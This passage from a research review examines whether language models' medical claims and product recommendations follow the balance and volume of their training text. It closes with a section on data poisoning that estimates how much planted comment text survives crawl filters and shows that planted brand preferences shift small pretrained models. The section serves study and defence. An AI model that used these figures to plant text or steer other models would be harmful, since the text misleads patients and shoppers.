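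To compare the two measures across all 12 claims, the researchers scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral response and 2 for support, then added each model's scores for two versions of each question. The total had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. When they split the claims into halves by support ratio, Alpaca averaged 0.5 in the lower half and 1.5 in the upper half, while OLMo averaged 0.33 and 0.67. When they split them by the number of supporting documents, Alpaca averaged 1.33 in the lower half and 0.67 in the upper half, while OLMo averaged 0.5 in both.

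The support ratio predicted endorsement better than the raw count did, but the evidence is weak. Jia and colleagues don't consider either correlation strong. With only 12 claims, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Each half contained six claims, so OLMo's increase amounts to two points in total, which a single answer changing from denial to support would produce.

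### Why balance could matter more than volume

We would expect this result from frequency matching, which depends on a claim's share of the relevant text, not the total number of passages. A model that matched the frequencies in its text and then chose the more probable side would endorse a claim supported by 61% of the relevant text and reject one supported by 31%, even if the rejected claim had nine times as many supporting documents.

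Volume still affects whether a model learns something at all. Jia and colleagues also asked models to explain abbreviations from doctors' notes, a task with correct answers and no opposing sides. On one set of abbreviations, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.72 with the estimated number of documents that linked the abbreviation to its meaning. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in a collection of hospital notes, but only 12 Dolma documents included it alongside its meaning. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained it correctly.

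Heavy discussion of a claim can also change the balance between support and opposition. When a false claim becomes notorious, doctors, journalists and fact-checkers write rebuttals, which may be why the claim about 5G and COVID has about 47,000 opposing documents in Dolma. Few people rebut magnet therapy. If this explanation is right, models are most likely to repeat false claims that enough people post for a model to learn, but too few notice to rebut. Someone could also create this imbalance on purpose, by promoting peptides on Reddit or tampering with training data. NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

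The models may instead have responded to plausibility, since a link between fluoride and cancer sounds less far-fetched than microchips in vaccines. Their later training may also have included rebuttals of the most famous myths. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train models on versions of the same text with different support ratios, as Krestnikov did with math problems.

The support ratio also counts every document equally. In Dolma, the documents supporting disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few were research papers. Giving more weight to reliable sources would probably lower most of the ratios in the table.

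### How the question changes the answer

Jia and colleagues put two versions of each question to the three models and to LLaMA 3.1, whose training text isn't public. One version asked directly whether there was any evidence for a claim, while the other assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" (Chelation uses drugs that bind to metals in the body.)

| Type of question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
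|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposed the claim | 54% | 13% | 31% |

Across 12 claims, four models gave about 5 supportive answers out of 48 when asked directly and about 15 when the question presupposed the claim. All four correctly answered the direct question about chelation and cancer. When the question presupposed the benefit, Flan-T5 answered that doctors use chelation for cancer, while Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 implied that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training did no better overall, supporting 17% of the claims when asked directly and 27% when the question presupposed them.

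The training text could explain this effect too. People who write "How do magnets help arthritis?" usually then explain how magnets help, whereas "Is there any evidence that magnets help arthritis?" is a more natural heading for a sceptical article. The model's answer may therefore depend on the balance of opinion among texts that resemble the question, which could favor a myth far more than the balance across the web does. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't calculate separate ratios for the two kinds of text.

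The four general models had 7 to 11 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The study also measured a correlation across claims that differ in many ways, so it can't show that the balance of stance caused the answers.

### Mentions of a disease are not its prevalence

An earlier paper, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), looked at a different kind of medical knowledge: which groups of people have which diseases. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for different sexes and ethnic groups in The Pile, a public collection of training text. It then measured the probability models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease by that probability. For 15 diseases, it could compare the rankings with official US health statistics.

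In models trained only on The Pile, the rankings of demographic groups for each disease had almost no correlation with real prevalence. They usually correlated better with how often the training text mentioned each group with the disease, especially when the groups were sexes. That fits the idea that models learn from what people write about rather than from how common a disease is, but the match with the text was often poor, and it was generally weaker in larger models. For almost every disease, the models ranked Hispanic people second from last, while Indigenous people held that place in the ranking by mentions.

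The counts were also crude. They included "white" in "white blood cells" as a possible reference to ethnicity, because software to tell such uses apart was too slow for a collection of that size. Even perfect counts wouldn't have measured prevalence, which is the number of cases in a group divided by the number of people in it. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases in The Pile, as one might expect in text from countries where they are the largest group, but Indigenous people often have the highest prevalence. A model that learned only from the number of mentions would have no way to account for group size.

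### Outdated advice and retracted findings

Like the password rule in the opening example, many medical recommendations were once official advice but no longer are. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that outdated information is more common in training text than new findings, and that models can favor it for this reason.

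Outdated medical advice could outnumber its replacement online for years. Suppose people wrote about a treatment at a steady rate for 20 years, all recommending it. A new guideline then advises against it, and every writer changes sides that day. Two years later, the old advice still makes up 20/22 of the text, or 91%, and the new advice doesn't reach half until 20 years after the change. If the amount written each year instead doubles every five years, the new advice reaches half after about five years. Real writers don't all switch at once, which would lengthen the delay. But a model that has learned to connect advice with dates could give the newer advice well before it becomes the majority.

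Draelos and colleagues didn't test this argument. Mostly in late 2024, they collected answers to 222 questions that patients might ask from the public versions of four chatbots. Doctors judged 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama) of each chatbot's answers problematic, and 5% to 13% unsafe. An answer could be problematic for many reasons, including outdated content, missing warnings and a failure to ask about the patient's history. The doctors used a single label for false, outdated and otherwise problematic content. Only one doctor assessed the answers to each question, so a second doctor might have disagreed with some of these judgements.

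Retracted research raises a similar problem, because news stories and blog posts about a paper can stay online after the journal withdraws it. Most retractions attract hardly any attention, so a model could learn a withdrawn finding from many documents and its withdrawal from a handful. The best-known retracted paper, which suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in 1998, is an exception. Its retraction by *The Lancet* in 2010 was a major news story, and probably accounts for some of the 100,000 or so Dolma documents that oppose the claim.

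Web search gives a model access to newer guidance, but DeVerna and colleagues point out that searching many sources doesn't guarantee that the most reliable ones come first. They also say that nobody knows how often chatbots give outdated advice in everyday use, because only the companies can see the conversations. They cite the case of a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him.

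### False claims in hospital notes and on social media

A patient may also paste a document into a chatbot and ask about it, and the advice can then depend on what the document says. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this on 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, 140 examples of health misinformation from public forums, and short medical scenarios written for the test. They asked the models to identify anything medically incorrect or made up.

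According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, the models accepted nearly a third of the false claims overall. They accepted almost half of those in discharge notes and far fewer of those from social media. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models treated as ordinary medical advice.

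The models may have trusted the clinical style of the notes, much as the models tested by Schuster and colleagues favored government agencies over social media accounts. But the false claims also differed, because the forum posts contained health rumours already in circulation, which other people may have refuted in the models' training text, while doctors had just made up the recommendations in the notes. A fairer comparison would put the same false claim in both kinds of text.

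Omar and colleagues also rewrote their prompts to include ten kinds of faulty argument. An appeal to popularity, which treats a claim as true because many people believe it, reduced acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. An appeal to authority increased it. Saying that everybody believes something is a familiar sign of a weak argument, and a model can learn to discount it, so the drop doesn't establish that models resist popularity as a guide to truth. That sign is missing when ten retrieved pages each repeat a claim without mentioning its popularity. Metales and colleagues found that repeated reports of this kind raised acceptance in several models.

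### Which mental health treatments do chatbots name?

Most of these studies asked about specific claims, but patients often ask what they should do. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 short descriptions of people with conditions such as depression, insomnia and binge-eating disorder. Each had three versions, written as if by a doctor, a relative or the person affected. To these they added either a general request for a recommendation or a question about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

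For some conditions, the models agreed almost completely. For chronic insomnia, 91.7% of answers to the general and therapy questions recommended a form of cognitive behavioural therapy designed for insomnia. Draelos and colleagues had cited recommending sleeping pills first, instead of this therapy, as an example of problematic advice. Current models therefore usually include the insomnia treatment that doctors prefer.

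App recommendations are harder to assess. The models recommended Headspace and Calm, two widely downloaded wellness apps, for all 19 descriptions. One of the two was the most recommended app for seven descriptions, mostly of conditions with no specialized digital tool. That could be popularity bias or a reasonable choice of a general relaxation app when nothing more specific exists.

Flathers and colleagues note that a model may name an option often because it is common in the training text. They therefore also had 29 of the models rate long lists of options from −3 to +3 for each case, so the models didn't have to generate the names themselves. In all 76 combinations of condition and type of treatment, the models tended to give higher ratings to the options they recommended more often, with a median rank correlation of 0.57.

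The ratings make it less likely that the models name options only because the names are easy to recall. They can't rule out an effect of discussion volume, because a model's rating of Headspace and its recall of the name both come from the same training text. The audit didn't measure how well known each option was, and it deliberately had no answer key. To test the effect of name recognition directly, researchers could describe two apps with identical trial results, give one a famous name and the other an invented one, and then swap the names.

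The form of the question had a much clearer effect. One description was about ordinary stress that needed no treatment. When Flathers and colleagues asked generally what the models would recommend, 6.5% of answers included Headspace. When they asked whether the models would recommend any apps, 84% did. On the rating scale, the same models gave Headspace an average of 2.2 and "no digital intervention" an average above 2.6, so they recommended an app they had rated lower than using none.

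The models' advice also depended on who the user appeared to be. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked the general question, the models recommended it in 92% of answers to doctors, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. Twenty models never mentioned it to patients, even though they rated it favourably, at about +2, for all three groups. Neither the evidence nor the amount of online discussion differed between the versions. Part of the gap may be due to the descriptions, because the doctors' versions always named the condition and the others often didn't.

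Patients also saw more brand names. When an answer named the antidepressant sertraline, it included the brand name Zoloft 35% of the time for patients and 17% for doctors. Flathers and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects marketing or a switch to everyday language. A model that matches the style of the question would use the names laypeople use, including those that advertising has made familiar.

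### Where models resist popular myths

Models are most reliable on well-known myths, especially when the user asks about them directly. Even the small models that Jia and colleagues tested denied most of the 12 claims when asked directly. Larger models tend to do better. Omar and colleagues found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. However, a medium-sized model was among the most resistant.

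COVID-19 is a useful example because it attracted an enormous amount of false talk and an enormous effort to correct it. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, asked seven models to judge 9,088 public health claims that journalists had labelled true or false. The models were wrong on 28% to 44% of the claims. They did best on COVID-19 and also did well on claims from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They did worst on general health topics and abstracts from *Nature*'s website.

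Garg and Fetzer suggest three reasons. First, news text is common in training data, while *Nature* articles are often behind a paywall. Second, news claims are short and direct, while scientific abstracts put several cautious findings into one sentence. Third, developers put special effort into correcting myths about COVID-19. Garg and Fetzer didn't test any of these reasons. The first two could explain why models do better on news than on science even if the models are no better at resisting myths.

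A model can therefore reject a famous myth for at least two reasons. Its training text may contain more rebuttals than endorsements, or its developers may have trained it to reject the claim whatever the text says. The difference matters for claims that neither fact-checkers nor developers have noticed. A model that rejects the link between vaccines and autism because 69% of the relevant documents do so has no particular safeguard against a myth about magnets that most of the relevant documents support.

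## Do product recommendations follow quality or online conversation?

Consumer organizations test some products in laboratories, but no panel of specialists issues guidelines on which cordless drill to buy. Most writing about products comes from buyers, sellers and websites that earn money from sales. A chatbot therefore has much more text about brands to draw on than reliable evidence about which products are good.

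Three studies published in 2026 seem to conflict. One found that a brand's popularity hardly matters to AI models, another that it matters almost everywhere, and a third that models always recommend a familiar brand unless a rival has a slightly better rating. Most of the conflict arises because the studies defined popularity differently and varied in how much other information the models had about the products.

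### Which brands do models name from memory?

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. The prompts gave no details about the buyer, and the models couldn't search the web. The researchers made each request 40 times per model, for a total of 1,200 lists.

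Each brand's score is its mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of the points it gets from each list. A brand gets 1 point for a list in which it comes first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 for a list that leaves it out. If a brand comes first in one run, comes third in the next and is missing from the last, its MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44.

Many established brands scored zero, including L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for jackets, Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, and Braun and Philips for coffee makers. The limit of five brands explains some of this, because DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled every list of drills. Still, such agreement among six models from three companies is striking.

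Malthouse and colleagues measured popularity by salience, a score from the market research firm Kantar for how readily a brand comes to buyers' minds. Salience had little systematic relationship with MRR. Even among cruise lines, where the two most salient brands did well, Disney had a salience of 111 and an MRR of only 0.015, while Viking had a much higher MRR with a salience of 70. But Kantar mostly tracks leading brands, so the comparison can show whether models favor the most famous of these but provides little evidence about how famous brands do against obscure ones.

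The researchers then ran a regression on 82 brands with five measures of public attention, adjusting for product category. A positive coefficient means that brands with more of that kind of attention tended to have a higher MRR when the other measures were equal.

| Measure of attention | Coefficient | Standard error | Coefficient ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search interest | 1.06 | 0.21 | 4.9 |
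| News mentions | 0.58 | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| Online conversation | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Wikipedia page views | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.5 |
| Advertising spending | −0.14 | 0.10 | −1.4 |

Only search interest and news mentions were statistically significant, which requires a ratio of about 2 or more in either direction. The five measures overlap a lot, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. Malthouse and colleagues therefore also used ridge regression and the lasso, two methods that shrink unstable coefficients towards zero. Search interest was again the strongest predictor, but online conversation came second, and the coefficient for news mentions fell to zero or close to it.

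Product recommendations are linked to search interest regardless of the statistical method, but their link to online conversation depends on the method used. Search interest measures how many people look for a brand, not how much is written about it. News mentions and online conversation are closer to discussion volume, but the evidence linking them to recommendations is weaker. None of these results shows what causes a recommendation.

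### Does web search help lesser-known brands?

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured popularity by the number of Google searches for a brand's name in Italy. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. They asked each question with and without web search, and with and without a description of the buyer, and repeated every combination ten times, which gave 19,200 answers.

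More popular brands got more mentions in 23 of the 24 combinations of engine, sector and search setting. With search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, both in the answer text and among the cited websites.

On average, web search did not reduce popular brands' advantage over obscure ones, even though it can find products that the model doesn't remember. A tenfold rise in Google searches for a brand was associated with 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers when the model's web search was off and 0.89 more when it was on.

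These numbers are small partly because most questions in a sector are about products that a given brand doesn't sell. An answer about treadmills, for example, wouldn't include a maker of tennis rackets. Adidas sells hiking shoes, running shoes and padel rackets, so it has more chances of being mentioned than a specialist does, whatever the model has learned about its quality. Some of the advantage of popular brands may therefore come from their wider range of products.

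The average also combines changes in opposite directions. For insurance, turning search on raised the slope from 0.71 to 1.52 on GPT-5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.97 on Perplexity. For sport on Perplexity, it lowered the slope from 0.79 to 0.45. Gemini searched the web in only 44% of the answers where it could have. When it searched, its slope was 0.95, compared with 1.34 with search off. The two sets of questions may differ, though, because Gemini determined when to search.

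### Brand names in a model's own search queries

Search may not help lesser-known brands much because the model writes the queries. Monaco and colleagues could see the order of GPT-5.5's searches. Its first query already included 7% of the travel brands it mentioned from the least popular fifth and 45% of those from the most popular fifth. The questions named no brands and the model had not yet seen any web page, so these names came from its parametric memory. In insurance the share rose only from 1% for the least popular fifth to 8% for the most popular, and the other two sectors showed no significant difference.

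In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found a similar pattern in 651 questions about US home internet service. They first asked GPT-5.4 nano, the model behind their ChatGPT tests, to recommend brands without searching. With search on, the model included a brand in its queries in 67% of cases if it had already recommended that brand for the same question, and in 11% if it hadn't.

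A search query that contains a brand name tends to return pages about that brand, so the sources can appear to support a recommendation the model was already likely to make. Monaco and colleagues found that at least one returned source named the brand for 95.5% of GPT-5.5's mentions, but this doesn't show that the source prompted the mention. Chen and Koudas applied a stricter check by counting only the pages an answer cited. For 46% of the brands that ChatGPT brought up itself, no cited page named the brand.

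Little-known brands depend much more on what the search finds. Chen and Koudas also studied small companies that sell software to architects, engineers and builders. Without search, ChatGPT's model named the tracked companies for only 2% to 16% of the questions. If an answer cited an independent page that named one of these companies, the odds that the answer named it too were about 40 times as high, compared with about 4 times as high for internet providers.

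### Popularity and familiarity

A model may favor a brand because the brand is popular or only because the model recognizes the name. Monaco and colleagues separated these two explanations in an experiment with 24 of their questions. For each question, they had four models rank five product pages, and they changed only the names on one page. For example, a page about an Asics running shoe could name the brand as Asics, the better-known Nike, the lesser-known Mizuno or an invented brand called Kervino.

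The page's average rank fell from 3.21 to 3.65 when invented names replaced its real brand and product names. The brand name accounted for 0.30 of this 0.44-position drop and the product name for 0.14.

Among real brands, greater fame made no clear difference to a page's ranking. When the page carried the name of another real brand, it ranked only 0.05 positions higher under the better-known name than under the lesser-known one (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22), although the better-known brand typically had more than 200 times as many Google searches. Even under the lesser-known name, the page ranked 0.19 positions higher than under the invented one.

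Every real brand in the test had already appeared in some model's answers, so none was truly obscure. Online discussion may help a brand mostly by giving models enough text to learn its name, and more text may add little after that. This would fit the results, but nobody has tested it by counting the text about each brand.

Brand recognition can also lower a product's ranking. Chen and Koudas gave models five products with profiles of equal length, and either showed or hid the brand names. Showing the names changed how often each product reached the top three. This change was 2.1 times as large as the change from rerunning an identical prompt for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as large for Gemini's. With ChatGPT's model, Spectrum's rate of reaching the top three fell by 33 percentage points, while Google Fiber's rose by 12. Spectrum is one of the largest US internet providers, so a model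 that just favored names it had seen often would have moved it up. The provider questions were about fiber internet and Spectrum is mainly a cable company, so the model may have used real knowledge that the profiles left out.

### How small an advantage can beat a familiar brand?

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave models much less information than a full web page. Each model saw ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, ingredients, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The same thing happened with USB cables and batteries.

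The real brand lost this advantage when a rival had slightly better figures. The researchers estimated that an invented brand would win half of two-product comparisons if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. They got these thresholds by interpolating between the results for identical products and those for the smallest advantages they tested.

The pooled thresholds don't describe every model. With a 0.1-star rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of comparisons on GPT-4o-mini and 83% on Gemini, but only 22% on Claude Sonnet. Larger advantages raised Claude's figure to no more than about 42.5%, so the real brand won most comparisons on Claude at every rating advantage.

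Chu and Hou also calculated how much each factor contributed to a product's rank across 14,395 trials. Brand explained 1.2% of the variance, position in the list 6.5%, and the product's rating, price and reviews 82.4%.

The low figure for brand partly reflects the study's design. The products had high, medium or low specifications, and gaps that wide account for most of the variance in any ranking. Real and invented brands both ranked first with high specifications and near the bottom with low ones. With medium specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented one 5.6. That four-place gap matters to shoppers, who often choose among products with similar prices and ratings.

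A simple search component showed no such preference. In a small test with moisturizers and sunscreens, Chu and Hou used software to pick the five descriptions that best matched the user's request. When all the descriptions were neutral, the real brand was never among the five, so the models never recommended it. The query in this test described the user and the type of product, whereas GPT-5.5's queries often named popular travel brands.

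### Review counts and unchecked claims

Chu and Hou count the number of reviews as a sign of product quality, but it measures discussion volume. Doubling the number of reviews while keeping the rating the same gave the invented brand 79.7% of wins, compared with 64.3% for raising its rating by a tenth of a star.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, an average of 5,000 ratings has a standard error of about 0.014 stars, and an average of 10,000 has a standard error of about 0.010. The extra reviews therefore add almost no information about what buyers think, though they may show that the product is more popular. So part of the 82.4% is a response to volume. Star ratings are a better guide, but they measure buyers' opinions, and buyers can't easily tell whether a sunscreen blocks as much light as its label says.

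Chu and Hou then made all the figures equal again and added sales copy to the invented brand's description. A made-up claim about dermatologists and a peer-reviewed trial with 120 people raised the brand's share of wins from about 4% to 73.3%, as much as an extra 0.17 stars would. Another text, which described the product as trending in skincare communities, with thousands of positive reviews and a 92% improvement rate, raised the share to 50.7%. That text is partly a claim about discussion volume, and the models differed widely in how they responded. With this text, the invented brand won 81% of the time on Gemini, 69% on GPT-4o-mini and 7% on Claude Sonnet.

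More extravagant claims of evidence raised the win rate to 92.5% on GPT-4o-mini but cut it from 55% to 8.8% on Claude Sonnet. Claims that the product was about to sell out had little effect on the pooled result, which was 11.6%.

Monaco and colleagues had product pages rewritten in three ways, including a more authoritative style, while keeping every fact the same. The rewritten pages gained an average of 0.02 positions, which was not statistically significant. The models therefore seem to respond more to extra claims than to a confident tone, although the two experiments used different products and amounts of text.

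An invented claim helped a seller most when no other seller made it. Chu and Hou varied how many of the nine invented brands claimed to have clinical evidence, while the real brand kept a neutral description.

| Invented brands making the claim | Share of recommendations going to the real brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

A single seller with the claim took 80.2% of recommendations. When all nine sellers made the claim, they took 6.2% combined, or less than 1% each. The claim no longer set any of them apart, so the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar name.

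Invented brands that didn't make the claim got no recommendations in 1,414 trials, but they had also received none when no brand made it. They therefore lost no recommendations by staying out, although Chu and Hou describe the result as a penalty for doing so. The nine brands also made their claims in the same style. Real sellers would vary theirs, so the claims might not cancel out as neatly. Sellers would also have to get the model to read their text.

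### Why the three studies seem to disagree

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Brands compared | What the model had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthouse and colleagues | Leading brands with higher or lower salience | A product category | Little relationship |
| Malthouse and colleagues | Brands with more or less search interest | A product category | More search interest, higher MRR |
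| Monaco and colleagues | Brands with more or fewer Google searches | A short question, with or without web search | More searches, more mentions |
| Monaco and colleagues | Two real brands, one better known | Five full product pages | No significant difference |
| Monaco and colleagues | Real and invented brands | Five full product pages | Real brand 0.44 positions higher |
| Chu and Hou | Real and invented brands | Identical product figures | Real brand always won |
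| Chu and Hou | Real and invented brands | Slightly better figures for the invented brand | Invented brand usually won, except on Claude when the advantage was in rating |

Much of the dispute about popularity is over what the word means. Malthouse and colleagues use it to mean salience and treat search interest as a separate measure of visibility, while Monaco and colleagues use it to mean search volume. Both studies find that brands with more Google searches get more recommendations.

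The experiments with invented brands suggest that models default to recognition, relying on it most when they have little other information. The name determined the choice when the figures were identical, but moved a product by less than half a position when the models could read full pages. Claude's resistance to better-rated rivals shows that the default isn't absolute, and Spectrum's fall shows that a familiar name can also bring in unfavourable information.

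Preferring a familiar brand is often sensible. A real brand has customers and a reputation to lose, unlike an invented one, so a model that avoids invented brands isn't necessarily making a mistake. A fairer test of whether this preference harms newcomers would use real companies founded after the models' training data ended.

### Stated needs and buyer personas

If models rely on recognition because they lack other information, telling them what the buyer needs should make famous brands less dominant. Malthouse and colleagues tested this with Craftsman drills and L.L.Bean jackets, which had never appeared in the original lists. They wrote 20 requests for each product without naming any brand. In one, a hobbyist who watches YouTube tutorials needs a drill for home projects, not professional work.

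Craftsman's share of the lists rose from zero to 35.4%, and L.L.Bean's from zero to 5.4%. When the prompts used wording from the brands' own marketing, the shares rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The models evidently had information about both brands but often left them out when answering ordinary requests. The researchers chose these two brands because they had scored zero, so their shares could only rise. Other brands' shares may change less.

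The models may omit such brands more because of the kind of text written about them than the amount. For drills and jackets, the models tended to recommend premium brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx. Enthusiasts who write about the "best" hiking jacket may favor expensive ones, even if more people own and discuss cheaper brands. A request that resembles those articles would then lead the models to recommend the same brands. Malthouse and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the models didn't favor premium brands in every category.

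Descriptions of the buyer had a smaller effect in Italy, where popular brands kept most of their advantage. Monaco and colleagues put a three-sentence persona before the question, such as a parent of young children who had just taken up sport and wanted to spend as little as possible. Without a persona, a tenfold rise in Google searches was associated with 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. This fell to 0.80 with the main persona and to 0.85 when they changed the persona's attitude to price. When they changed its life stage or experience instead, the figure was 0.89, which was not significantly different from 0.98.

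In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues at the company Unusual tested ten personas, including a solo founder and a purchasing executive at a large company. They measured the overlap between two sets of recommended brands as the number of brands in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.42 to 0.51 between batches of answers to the same persona and 0.22 to 0.35 between different personas.

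Category leaders stayed the same about 80% of the time when the persona changed, while up to 75% of mid-sized brands changed. The 75% figure probably overstates the effect of personas, because sets of brands already differed by about half between batches for the same persona, and Jack and colleagues had too little data to calculate a separate baseline for mid-sized brands.

### What is missing: independent measures of quality

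None of the three studies compared its recommendations with independent tests of the products. DeWalt may top the lists because it makes the best drills, because people look it up more, or for both reasons.

In *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) defined popularity bias as recommending films that are more popular than the ones the user usually watches. By this measure, a simple recommender built on a language model was less biased than traditional systems. The measure is reasonable for films, but a buyer's past purchases can't show whether a car seat will protect a child in a crash.

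Recommendations from online communities are not a good standard for judging models' product advice. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) compared models' answers with Reddit replies to the same requests. For cars, the models' picks matched a car named in the replies only 21% to 25% of the time. But the typical request had five replies, and the software that extracted product names could include cars that people had advised against. Several cars may also suit the same buyer. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that either the model or the community was wrong.

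Even simple requirements were hard to check. Hallak and colleagues collected 3,129 answers from seven models to 149 requests that specified a type of gearbox or which wheels the engine should drive. They could check only about an eighth of the answers, of which 356 met the requirement and 34 did not. Half of those 34 came from one small model, Mistral-14B. For most of the answers they could not check, the recommendation was too vague or the facts were unavailable.

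Consumer organizations have compared chatbots' suggestions with their own test results. Which?'s *AI told us to buy these products* reports that ChatGPT recommended a Joie car seat that had scored 42% in the British organization's tests. Which? had issued a safety alert about the seat because it did poorly in a frontal crash test, although it had passed the less demanding tests required by regulators. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports that Meta AI recommended a portable cot with a mattress that the Australian organization considered soft enough to pose a suffocation risk. Kmart, which sells the cot, disputes this and cites tests by other laboratories.

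The US organization Consumer Reports found more mixed results for cars. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost always recommended the very reliable Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, but also four models that were far from the top of Consumer Reports' reliability ratings.

These are individual examples, so they don't show how often chatbots recommend bad products. The organizations also didn't measure how much people had written about each product, so discussion volume may have had nothing to do with the mistakes. To check for a link, researchers would need test scores and a measure of discussion volume for the same products, and they would have to ask chatbots for specific products. CHOICE notes that chatbots tend to recommend brands rather than specific products, and one brand may make both a good coffee maker and a bad one.

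The number of favourable articles about a product is weak evidence of its quality if none of the writers tested it. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet* says that publishers commonly recommend products without investigating whether they are any good, because they need sales commissions to replace lost advertising income.

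## Can planted text change what a model learns in training?

Some of the people who write about products and treatments would like AI models to repeat their claims. One way to attempt this is data poisoning, which means planting text in training material in order to change how a model behaves. The text must pass several stages before it can affect an answer. A crawler, which is software that copies web pages, has to collect it, and the developer's filters have to keep it. The model then has to learn from it and still show the effect after later training. (Planted pages can also influence answers through web search, which involves no training.)

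### How much planted text reaches the training data?

Most poisoning experiments add text directly to the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would reach training data from the open web. They studied comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own. To avoid posting false claims on real sites, they took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced comments with planted ones. They then ran the pages through the processing steps used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

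| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,440 |
| Page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% | 700 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 280 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 130 |

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed. Most fail because the page has no comment section, and the rule-based filters remove the most pages after that. Removing duplicates made no difference, probably because the software compared whole pages, so different articles with the same comment didn't count as duplicates. The planted text also made little difference to the filters, which passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with the original ones.

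Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. But that comparison assumes someone tries to plant text on every page in the archive. The simulation also left out spam protection, which would stop some comments, and leading developers may use different filters. Text in online advertisements never got through, because crawlers don't save it.

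### Planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues also trained models on web text with short planted passages that favored one well-known name over another: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then instruction-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of good answers, without any planted text. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the promoted name than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without planted text.

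| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% planted | Pretrained, 0.1% planted | After instruction tuning, 0.001% | After instruction tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Planted text clearly changed the pretrained models. But in the largest one, instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and the remaining two or three points could be due to chance, since the test had only 20 items for each pair of names. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards. The test also compared the probabilities of fixed sentences, so it doesn't show what a chatbot would recommend in conversation.

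### Medical misinformation in The Pile

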